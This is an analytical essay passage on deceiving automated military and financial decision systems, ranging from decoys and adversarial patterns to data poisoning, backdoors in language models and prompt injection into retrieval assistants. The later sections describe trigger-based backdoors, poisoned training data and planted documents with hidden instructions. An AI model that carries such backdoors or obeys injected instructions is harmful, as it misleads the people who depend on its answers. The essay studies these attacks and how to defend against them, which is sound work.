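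This calculation assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. An attacker who can only paint a truck has no control over the riverbank around it, and has to choose the pattern before knowing the drone's height, the angle of the sun or the amount of mud on the roof. The camera also blurs and compresses the image. The attacker therefore has to find a pattern that works on average over many conditions:

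minimise E[*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*, δ)), *t*)],

where *g* is a randomly chosen way of photographing the painted object and E is the average over all of them. A pattern that survives these conditions usually has to be large and bold, so it is no longer invisible to people.

### Any wrong label or the right wrong label

*First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) stresses that an attacker can deceive a model without breaking into it. It cites an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system label it a mousetrap. That error hides the revolver, but it would be of little use to an attacker who needed the system to see a camera. Any error may be enough to hide an object or confuse a system, but reflexive control usually requires a particular one. If the model labels the three trucks as boats, the headquarters gets no alert about bridging vehicles,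 and the brigade stays where it is.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how often altered objects got a chosen wrong label and how often they got some other wrong label. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle, and took 100 photographs of it from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball with a pattern meant to get it labelled an espresso got that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the right one in 10.

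The difference grows when a deception depends on several errors. If each of three trucks fooled the model as often as the turtle did, and did so independently, the model would misread all three 94 per cent of the time but identify all three as bridging vehicles only 55 per cent of the time. At the baseball's rates, the figures would be 73 and 21 per cent. Athalye and colleagues also had full access to the classifier, and few attackers have such access to an enemy's system.

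Results on commercial products are more mixed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over well to others, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the system in every frame as the car approaches. Memory may help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since the car can also store a false detection.

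Text in camera images can also mislead newer systems that use language models to interpret those images. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed signs with misleading commands in view of simulated drones and cars and a real robotic vehicle, and the commands changed what the machines did. Such signs suit reflexive control better than painted patterns because attackers can spell out the action they want, although bystanders can read the signs too.

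The US defence research agency DARPA has funded two programmes on such attacks. GARD, which ran until about 2024, mainly produced shared tools for testing attacks and defences, along with a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. SABER, launched in 2025, is meant to build a team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under operational conditions. DARPA's description of SABER lists what the team should test but includes no success rates. The case for adversarial patterns as battlefield weapons therefore still rests mostly on laboratory results and civilian products, while decoys have a much longer record in war.

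### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From late 1967, the United States tried to automate the search for North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply network through Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes a network of some 20,000 sensors, most of which detected sounds or ground vibrations. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each signal to a place on an electronic map.

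If the sensors in a string went off one after another, analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where it would be. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. They bombed a zone because nobody had seen a truck. Wind, thunder and frogs also set off the sensors. In principle, anything that shook the ground or sounded like an engine could cause an airstrike on empty jungle if it set off the sensors in the right order.

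According to the magazine, the North Vietnamese tried to exploit this by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in trees to fool sensors that detected human scent. In *The War against Trucks*, the US Air Force's official history of the campaign, Nalty (2005) writes that soldiers who knew roughly where a sensor had landed could destroy it, avoid it or deceive it, "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises". Nalty gives no case of a recording that drew a strike. An enthusiasts' website, *tales from the ho chi minh trail igloo white*, repeats a story that trucks drove in circles round sensors to imitate large convoys, but describes such claims as unverified.

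The evidence that the Americans misjudged their results is much stronger. Nalty reports that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. The US Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would leave 11,500. Senate staff noted that one year's claims exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam.

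The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has partly defended the claims, pointing out that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force said it had hit. But Nalty notes that North Vietnam was also preparing its 1972 offensive and may have ordered many of the trucks for that. He quotes a general who doubted anyone could prove that sensor-guided night strikes had "killed a single truck".

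This evidence doesn't show how much of the error came from deception. Darkness, jungle and optimistic pilots could have produced most of it. The North Vietnamese also got trucks through without false signals, by using roads the Americans hadn't found and running convoys just before dark, when the gunships' heat sensors worked badly and the black aircraft stood out against the sky. The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, but the campaign never stopped the traffic. Igloo White is good evidence that an automated system can be open to false inputs, but it offers only weak support for the claim that anyone steered the system to a chosen decision.

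### Kosovo's missing tanks

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days to make them leave Kosovo. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles under trees and in villages and put out decoys. Dejevsky (2000) reports in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* that the decoys included a plastic bridge, which NATO aircraft hit repeatedly, and dummy weapons built from logs. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) remembers seeing more and more decoys as the war went on.

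After the war, the two sides and the press published very different counts of the equipment NATO had hit. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, compares most of them. The Serbian figures come from Rebecca Grant's *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000). Grant had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the war.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
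|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

*Newsweek* took its figure of 14 destroyed tanks from a draft report by a team that searched Kosovo for wrecks. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) explains that the team also found 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, so the figure comparable to NATO's 93 is 26. NATO's count also includes strikes that left no wreck but had other evidence, such as cockpit video. The gap between 93 and 14 is therefore not the number of decoys NATO hit, though people sometimes read it that way.

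The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* breaks down the 181 strikes that pilots reported against tanks and self-propelled guns:

| NATO's finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Supported by other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate reports of the same hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

NATO thus identified only 5 per cent of these strikes as attacks on decoys. The true share could be higher, since some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit decoys. Some of the 67 strikes that other sources supported may have done so too, because a video can show a bomb hitting a tank-shaped object without showing what the object was. Across all types of vehicle, Grant reports 25 strikes on decoys out of 1,102.

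The main dispute concerns the 67 missing vehicles. Grant argues that the Serbs had time to tow damaged ones away and brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to do so. RAND's researchers reply that Yugoslav forces had few such transporters, that the search team found no drag marks, and that the departing units looked fit to fight. Fisk reports in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (1999) that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the withdrawal alone.

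The *Newsweek* reporter John Barry also questioned how NATO had reached 93. In a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said NATO's analysts had found support for only 77 strikes and then reclassified 16 repeat hits as separate kills. Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control treaty show its national stock of tanks falling by nine, from 1,025 to 1,016, though RAND cautions that Yugoslavia could have misreported the figures. On balance, the evidence favours RAND's conclusion that the damage was fairly small.

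Decoys led pilots to bomb worthless objects, as the Yugoslav army presumably intended. NATO first counted some of those strikes as successes, so the decoys also corrupted its feedback. But hiding probably saved more tanks than decoys did. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, argued that driving the army into hiding was a success, since tanks under trees could not operate freely.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

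Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukrainian cities. Maurin describes the two main types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small, light drone looks much like an armed Shahed. The Shahed is the long-range attack drone Russia uses in the largest numbers.

Maurin cites media reports that decoys make up 50 per cent of the drones, and links to a statement by a Ukrainian spokesman, Ihnat, that put their share at about 40 per cent. The mix keeps changing. h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports Ukrainian figures of just over 1,900 drones for the last full week of November, including 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds. Older Shaheds and decoys together made up the remaining 40 per cent or so, so the decoys' share must have been smaller than that.

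A decoy costs less than $10,000, according to Maurin, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. The defender may know perfectly well that half the drones are fake. If it can't tell which half, it still has to decide whether to fire at each one. Let *d* be the share of decoys, *D* the damage an armed drone would do and *c* the cost of an interceptor that always hits. Firing makes sense as long as

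(1 − *d*) × *D* > *c*.

Suppose an armed drone would do $4 million of damage and a missile to shoot it down costs $1 million. If half the incoming drones are decoys, letting one through costs $2 million on average, so the defender fires. Firing at every target makes financial sense until decoys exceed 75 per cent of the drones. In a raid of 100 drones, half of them decoys, the defender spends $50 million shooting down decoys that cost Russia less than $500,000 in total.

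As in Bayesian persuasion, enough of the signals are true that the defender does what the initiator wants without making a mistake. This is a clearer case of reflexive control than Igloo White or Kosovo because the initiator wants a specific decision, the defender makes it freely, and a radar reflector on an unarmed drone has no obvious purpose except to draw a response.

Ukraine responded by making interception cheaper. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) follows the development of its interceptor drones, and Maurin gives a price of $2,500 for one of them, the Sting. At that price, the defender still fires at every decoy, but shooting down all 50 costs $125,000, probably less than Russia paid for them. Decoys can still use up operators' time and draw interceptors away from armed drones, effects that the formula leaves out.

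In the same November week, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jet Shaheds and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that Ukraine did not stop 255 jet Shaheds and about 70 other drones. The 91 per cent figure includes decoys, so it doesn't show how many armed drones of the older type got through.

Maurin, who sells decoys, proposes that they can fool AI classifiers, but he has not observed this, and these figures are not evidence of it. He expects a new false signature to work best when the enemy first encounters it, because a classifier trained on confirmed examples can learn to label it as fake. Even then, he thinks a decoy might take up the system's capacity or an analyst's attention before they reject it.

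### Cancelled orders in *United States v. Coscia*

In one case from the financial markets, the targets were computer programs, and a court examined the initiator's method in detail. Michael Coscia ran Panther Energy Trading, a small firm that traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. In 2011 he had a programmer write two trading programs. For about ten weeks that year he used them to spoof the market, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them.

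Exchanges publish a list of the buy and sell orders waiting for a match. Many trading programs treat a large number of buy orders as a sign of demand that will raise the price. Coscia would place a small order to sell at slightly above the current price, followed by very large orders to buy just below it. Other traders' programs responded to the apparent demand by buying at his price. His software then cancelled the large orders and did the same in the other direction, with a small order to buy and large orders to sell. The cycle took less than a second.

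The appeals court illustrated the scheme with a copper trade. Coscia sold five contracts at 327.55 cents a pound and bought five back at 327.50. Each contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the gain was $62.50. Over the ten weeks, he made about $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have accepted them while they were on the market. But his software cancelled them after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone began to fill them, or once his small order had gone through. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 per cent of his small orders and only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to "pump" the market.

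In 2013 the US futures regulator ordered Coscia and his firm to give up the $1.4 million and pay an equal penalty. In November 2015 a federal jury in Chicago convicted him on six counts of commodities fraud and six of spoofing, in the first criminal trial under a 2010 law against spoofing. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2017.

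Coscia's scheme has every element of reflexive control. He chose the decision in advance (buy from me at this price), conveyed information that made it look sensible, and left the other programs to make it by their own rules. The exchange also gave him immediate feedback by reporting whether his small order had gone through. The verdict doesn't prove that the scheme fooled anyone, because the spoofing offence depends on the trader's intention to cancel, not on whether anyone fell for the orders. The evidence that the method worked is his repeated profit over thousands of trades.

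His success also depended on conditions that a headquarters can avoid. The other programs reacted within milliseconds, mostly to one public source of data, and no person reviewed each trade. A mistake cost each victim very little, so the victims had no strong reason to slow down and check.

### Who answers for a deceived strike

When a decoy draws a bomb in wartime, people living nearby may die. Suppose the initiator parks its three disguised trucks beside a northern village. The headquarters' decision aid identifies them as bridging vehicles, an officer approves an air strike on the place the initiator chose, and the bombs kill villagers.

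In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, starts from the rule that deceiving an enemy is generally lawful, with some narrow exceptions. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Corn writes that the law on harm resulting from such operations is unclear and depends heavily on the facts.

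One possible test of responsibility is control. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, an experts' guide to the law of armed conflict, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its later use, according to how much control they have and for how long. The initiator would therefore be responsible if it hacked a missile in flight and steered it into the village, but responsibility would be much harder to establish if it only jammed the missile, which then crashed there. The Manual suggests that a party may also be responsible if it could foresee the harm to civilians, at least under the general duty to take precautions.

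The disguised trucks fit this test badly because the initiator never touched the enemy's weapons or software. Corn doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to control, and he warns that treating it as control could relieve the deceived side of its duty to take precautions, such as checking what it is about to hit. Reflexive control makes the test even harder to apply, because the better it works, the more completely the initiator determines the outcome, even though the target by definition still makes the decision.

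Foreseeability seems a better basis for judging the initiator in this example. The initiator could have drawn the same strike by parking the trucks in an empty field, without endangering anyone, so it bears more blame when it chooses the village. Corn also asks what each side must do to ensure the provenance and reliability of the data its targeting systems use. He leaves the question open, but an officer who knows that the enemy forges signals will find it harder to defend a strike based on a single unchecked alert.

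## Corrupting what the system learns from

A decoy or a painted roof has to fool the headquarters on the day of the attack. An initiator can instead corrupt the training data beforehand, so that the model already misreads certain scenes when the attack begins. The drawback for the initiator is that the headquarters decides when to train its next model and which records to use.

### How planted examples change a model

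Suppose the headquarters trains its image model on 1,000 images of canvas-covered trucks, 900 labelled "truck" and 100 labelled "bridging vehicle", because some covered trucks carry bridge sections. A model that fits this data gives a new covered truck about a 10 per cent chance of being a bridging vehicle. If the initiator secretly adds 900 more images of covered trucks labelled "bridging vehicle", 1,000 of the 1,900 images have that label, and the estimate rises to about 53 per cent. The model now mislabels covered trucks everywhere, so an officer who tests it on ordinary footage will probably notice.

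The initiator can avoid this with a trigger, a feature that appears in every planted example and nowhere in the genuine data. Suppose it plants only 50 images of covered trucks with an odd marking on the door, all labelled "bridging vehicle". Because no genuine image has the marking, the model can fit all its data by treating the marking as the sign of a bridging vehicle. It still labels unmarked trucks correctly, so it passes ordinary tests. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

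Poisoning can either degrade a model or steer it, with or without a trigger. If the planted examples only make the model's labels unreliable, the headquarters loses a useful tool, but the initiator can't predict where the brigade will go. As with altered images, reflexive control requires the model to give one particular answer, such as "bridging vehicles beside the northern river".

### The 250-document experiment

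*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption held by many researchers, that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models were trained on more text, up to about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest.

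Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

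Making a model produce gibberish degrades it. The attack succeeds if the model outputs any nonsense, which a staff officer would notice at once. To steer a judgement, the poisoned model would have to weigh varied evidence and write a fluent, plausible case for sending the brigade north. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. It also says nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. Earlier researchers had found such behaviour harder to plant.

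Two of the team's other experiments came closer to steering. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model then complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. In both, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But a model can learn either behaviour as a single rule, without assessing a situation.

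Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues, in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made an older model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. This attack is more relevant to reflexive control because a reader could mistake a slanted assessment for an honest one.

The 250-document experiment did not establish whether such backdoors survive until a model is in use. When the team continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first round of training survive realistic safety training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack from start to finish.

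### False medical facts

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported a simulated attack in which the poisoned models stayed fluent. According to NYU Langone, the hospital group where they work, the researchers added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. They found a significantly greater risk of medical harm when as little as 0.001 per cent of the data was false. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or roughly 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

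Standard medical benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. The researchers also built a fact-checker that compares a model's answers with a structured database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. That figure doesn't measure false alarms. Experts could in principle screen the training data instead, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes this as impractical and far too expensive for datasets of this size.

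Plausible false advice is much closer to steering than gibberish is, but the attack made harmful answers more likely in general. A drug supplier who wanted doctors to prescribe one particular product would need a more specific effect. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that a different attack, which altered 1.1 per cent of a model's internal numbers, could insert chosen false facts while the model still did well on other medical tasks. This attack requires access to the model itself. For tools that rely on retrieval, prompt injection is often a more pressing danger than data poisoning, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

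### When clean data strengthens the poison

A headquarters that mixes honest records with poisoned ones to weaken them could strengthen their effect instead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this when they fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that did little by themselves, then added clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Effect measured | Poison only | With clean data |
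|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists written by a model under orders to speak German | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 requests for a bird, answered with archaic bird names | The name Michael | Answers in the style of a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | An instruction to do whatever passes the grading | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
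| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled "7" | A white patch in one corner | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first result is strange because the number lists contained no German. It relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated task if both started from the same original model. The bird and digit experiments show that clean data can strengthen poisoning without subliminal learning.

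In the digit experiment, the image classifier could already recognise all ten digits. The poisoned data contained 0 to 4 with a patch and the label "7", and 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch and with correct labels. The classifier could fit this data by learning either that the patch means 7 or that the shapes 0 to 4 now mean 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, only the patch could explain the false labels. The classifier then also labelled patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although the poisoned data had never mislabelled those digits. It labelled at most 0.3 per cent of images without the patch as 7.

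Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. Let *n*ₚ be the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. Two constants, *a* and *c*, express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

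If *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, their illustrative values, then 5,000 poisoned examples give an *L* of about 3 per cent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76 per cent, near the 72 per cent they observed for German. They treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why one of their models learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

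Suppose the headquarters distrusts a batch of captured drone footage. It trains a test model on that batch alone, finds nothing wrong, and merges the footage with its own records. Those records may supply the contrast that makes the trigger work, so the initiator doesn't have to plant any clean data.

Other experiments had found that clean data has no effect on poison or weakens it. The results probably differ partly because the clean data has to resemble the poison to strengthen it. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the 250-document experiment, clean text already vastly outnumbered the poison, so adding more may have provided little further contrast. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining, the first and largest round of training. Still,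 an attacker can make their digit classifier give a chosen answer at a chosen moment, which is what reflexive control needs from a model.

### The Farewell affair

During the Cold War, the United States let Soviet spies collect corrupted technology for Soviet engineers. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, had supplied about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to steal Western technology. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981. The documents showed what the KGB's technology collectors, known as Line X, still wanted.

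In January 1982, Gus Weiss of Reagan's National Security Council staff proposed to the CIA's director that the United States supply altered versions of those items that would look genuine on arrival but fail later. In *The Farewell Dossier*, published in the CIA's journal, Weiss lists faulty computer chips in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans that disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Oleson (2024) adds in *Farewell Dossier* that flawed stealth designs led Soviet scientists to waste time and money.

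There is good evidence that Vetrov spied and that the CIA programme existed. The evidence for particular effects is weaker, because much of it comes from Americans who took part or knew those who did. Their accounts and later ones also disagree about whether the Soviets found out. Weiss writes that nobody detected the programme, while Oleson quotes a report that the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and couldn't tell which items were sound.

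The most famous and most disputed claim comes from Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff. He wrote in 2004 that the CIA had doctored pipeline software that the KGB stole from a Canadian company. According to Reed, the software ran normally for a few months in 1982, then raised the pressure until the pipeline exploded in a fire visible from space. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), from a research group that collects declassified documents, reports finding no primary sources or US government documents that confirm his account.

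Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the likely region, gave a different explanation in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He said that a pipeline exploded there in April 1982 because builders had not allowed for temperature changes and marshy ground, and that he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year. Pchelintsev had an obvious reason to deny a CIA success, but the dates support him. Weiss made his proposal only in January, and Reed told an interviewer that the software ran for four or five months before the failure, which would put the failure after April. The scholar Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, considers the evidence too "thin and questionable" to prove the story.

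Even without the explosion, one step of the affair resembles reflexive control. The CIA wanted the Soviets to install particular goods, and they freely did so because those goods matched their own shopping list. After that, the CIA mostly aimed to cause failures and delays. Discovery usually ruins an attempt to steer a target, but it can help when the aim is to degrade the target. Weiss expected to gain even if the Soviets discovered the plan, because they would then distrust everything Line X had collected.

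### Reaching a military system

The CIA had a list of what its target wanted, and the target sought out the material itself. Few attackers on a military model would have that advantage. Anthropic points out that poisoners have mainly been limited by the difficulty of getting their material into the training data, not by the number of documents they can write. A general language model may learn from any public website, but a targeting model may learn mostly from the army's own cameras. The initiator can influence that footage by what it displays on the battlefield, such as the dummy tanks that the headquarters "destroys" for months, but the army's analysts choose the labels.

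Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, thinks a compromised engineer working on the enemy's AI would offer the best chance of poisoning its data. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on the West Point law blog Articles of War, he explains that this would also be the most difficult and riskiest method. An insider could learn which data the developers keep, but the enemy might catch the insider or feed them false information.

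Poisoned data has no effect until developers next train the model on it, and the effect may fade if they later train on clean data. Testing is better at catching general faults than faults that appear only with a specific trigger, because testers rarely happen to try the right one. But Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

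The initiator may not know whether any of this has worked. It could show the trigger to the enemy's cameras and watch for a reaction, but each test might expose the backdoor. Suppose the planted images have a 30 per cent chance of entering the training data. There is a 50 per cent chance that the headquarters retrains its model before the attack, a 50 per cent chance that the backdoor then survives testing and later training, and a 60 per cent chance that the trigger works through a real camera. The chance that all four happen is

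0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.045,

or 4.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an initiator would hesitate to stake an attack on a backdoor. The commander would still have to act on the false label as well. Poisoning makes more sense as a cheap addition to a plan that can succeed without it.

### Is poisoning a strategic threat?

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), argues that exposure to data poisoning is already a major strategic weakness. Propaganda has to reach people and persuade them, but poisoned data can influence people who never see it, through a search result or recommendation they trust. Governments and armies also depend on public data and models they do not control. False material can be cheap to plant but is expensive to find and remove.

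Hershkovitz adds that a human analyst and an AI system may both rely on the same corrupted source, such as Wikipedia. This is a serious problem for any staff that treats human review as an independent check, because an officer who confirms a model's claim using the same encyclopedia the model learned from adds no new evidence.

Hershkovitz is also concerned about dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or a trigger activates it. An initiator could prepare years in advance, and a defender could never be certain that a model is clean. But the longer the initiator waits, the more often the target will probably replace or retrain the model.

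The four main cases Hershkovitz presents are all civilian:

- Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot quickly changed its behaviour in 2016 by interacting with it.
- Work on Wikipedia and LAION, an image collection, showed in 2023 how small changes to public sources could enter training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from that year that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of one common training set.
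- The Russian-linked Pravda Network places manipulated content where developers may later collect it.
- A 2018 research study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

These cases suggest that poisoning is feasible and that some actors are trying to corrupt public information. None of them shows an enemy steering a military decision. Conti gives no confirmed military case either, though he wants the United States to use the method. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because armies would keep both successful attacks and discovered ones secret. Without such cases, the strategic argument rests on experiments and on the growing use of shared data. This evidence gives armies good reason to protect their training data now, but little basis for estimating how often poisoning would change a commander's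 decision.

### The law on poisoning as covert action

Conti argues that US law already permits secret poisoning of foreign military AI. Title 50 of the US Code covers covert action, which means trying to influence conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the government's role. Such operations require a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti wants planners to follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, by targeting military systems, weighing the risk to civilians, and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that an enemy might keep using a corrupted weapon and blame the United States for any civilians it kills.

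In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, Corn and Eric Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data behind China's AI research, though they do not recommend it. They think this would seldom amount to a use of force, and that no rule bans cyber sabotage as such. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters that international law leaves to each state. Their claim that states sabotage each other in peacetime rests partly on history, including the disputed pipeline explosion, which they present as fact.

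Corn and Jensen argue that coercion depends on the intended result, including whether the United States means to "dictate China's actions". By that test, steering a model to a chosen decision may be legally riskier than making the model unreliable. But reflexive control does not clearly count as coercion, because the target acts voluntarily.

In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026), Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues for restraint. He writes that poisoned data "rarely stays confined to a single military system" because civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets. The damage could reach hospitals or aid agencies, and developers may be unable to remove it fully. He says the law of armed conflict deals with data poisoning reasonably well during a war, but most poisoning would happen before one, when that law does not yet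 apply.

White looks for an answer in the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of war that keeps basic humanitarian protections in force in situations that treaties don't cover. He acknowledges that on the orthodox view the clause applies only in armed conflict, and that applying it in peacetime would not produce clear rules or solve the problem of proving who was responsible.

Much of the disagreement between Conti and White depends on whether an attacker can contain the effects, and the experiments give mixed evidence. Phrases similar to the triggers that Souly and colleagues planted seldom had the same effect. But in the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, an instruction that resembled the trigger produced harmful answers 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the original model. Their main result also means that poison that seems harmless in one dataset could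 become active when a civilian developer combines it with clean data. An attacker could limit this risk by poisoning only data that never leaves one army, but that data is the hardest to reach.

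## Steering language-model assistants through what they read

An initiator that cannot tamper with a model's training data may still be able to plant documents among those the model looks up. A planted document can take effect as soon as the software indexes it, without retraining, so the initiator can tailor it to the current situation.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose an officer asks the headquarters' assistant where the enemy has moved bridging equipment this week. The document store holds patrol reports, translated intercepts and press articles, cut into short passages. A search model has already turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It now converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest, often five. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that compares each passage with the question more carefully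 and puts the best ones first. The language model then receives the question and the chosen passages as one text and writes an answer, which may be all the officer reads.

To change the answer, a planted document has to meet two conditions. The search must return it, and its content must then outweigh whatever else the search returns. Let *D* be the genuine documents, *P* the planted ones and *q* the question. If *R* stands for the search and *A* for the language model, the initiator needs

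*A*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D* ∪ *P*)) = *r*,

where *r* is the answer it wants. This is a version of Tikhanychev's inverse problem, with *D* as the information the initiator cannot change and *P* as the information it can. If the search returns the planted document 80 per cent of the time, and the document then changes the answer half the time, the attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

To meet the first condition, the initiator must also guess what the officer will ask. A forged report about bridging vehicles has no effect if the officer asks about fuel deliveries.

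### False evidence and hidden instructions

A planted document can contain false evidence, such as a forged patrol report of bridging vehicles beside the northern river, or a prompt injection, such as an instruction for the assistant to omit all reports from the south.

Injected instructions and forged reports call for different defences. A patrol report doesn't need to contain instructions for the assistant, so developers can try to stop the model from obeying anything it retrieves, for example by separating instructions from data. But a model that never obeyed an injected instruction would still repeat the forged report, because its job is to base its answers on patrol reports. To catch the forgery, someone has to check where the report came from and whether independent evidence supports it.

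### Planting false evidence

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of false evidence. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. For each target question, the researchers picked a wrong answer and designed five texts to produce it, which they added to a database of 2,681,468 clean texts. The system gave the chosen answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with less than 70 per cent for each of five older attacks. Rewording the text and filtering out unnatural-sounding passages did not stop the attack.

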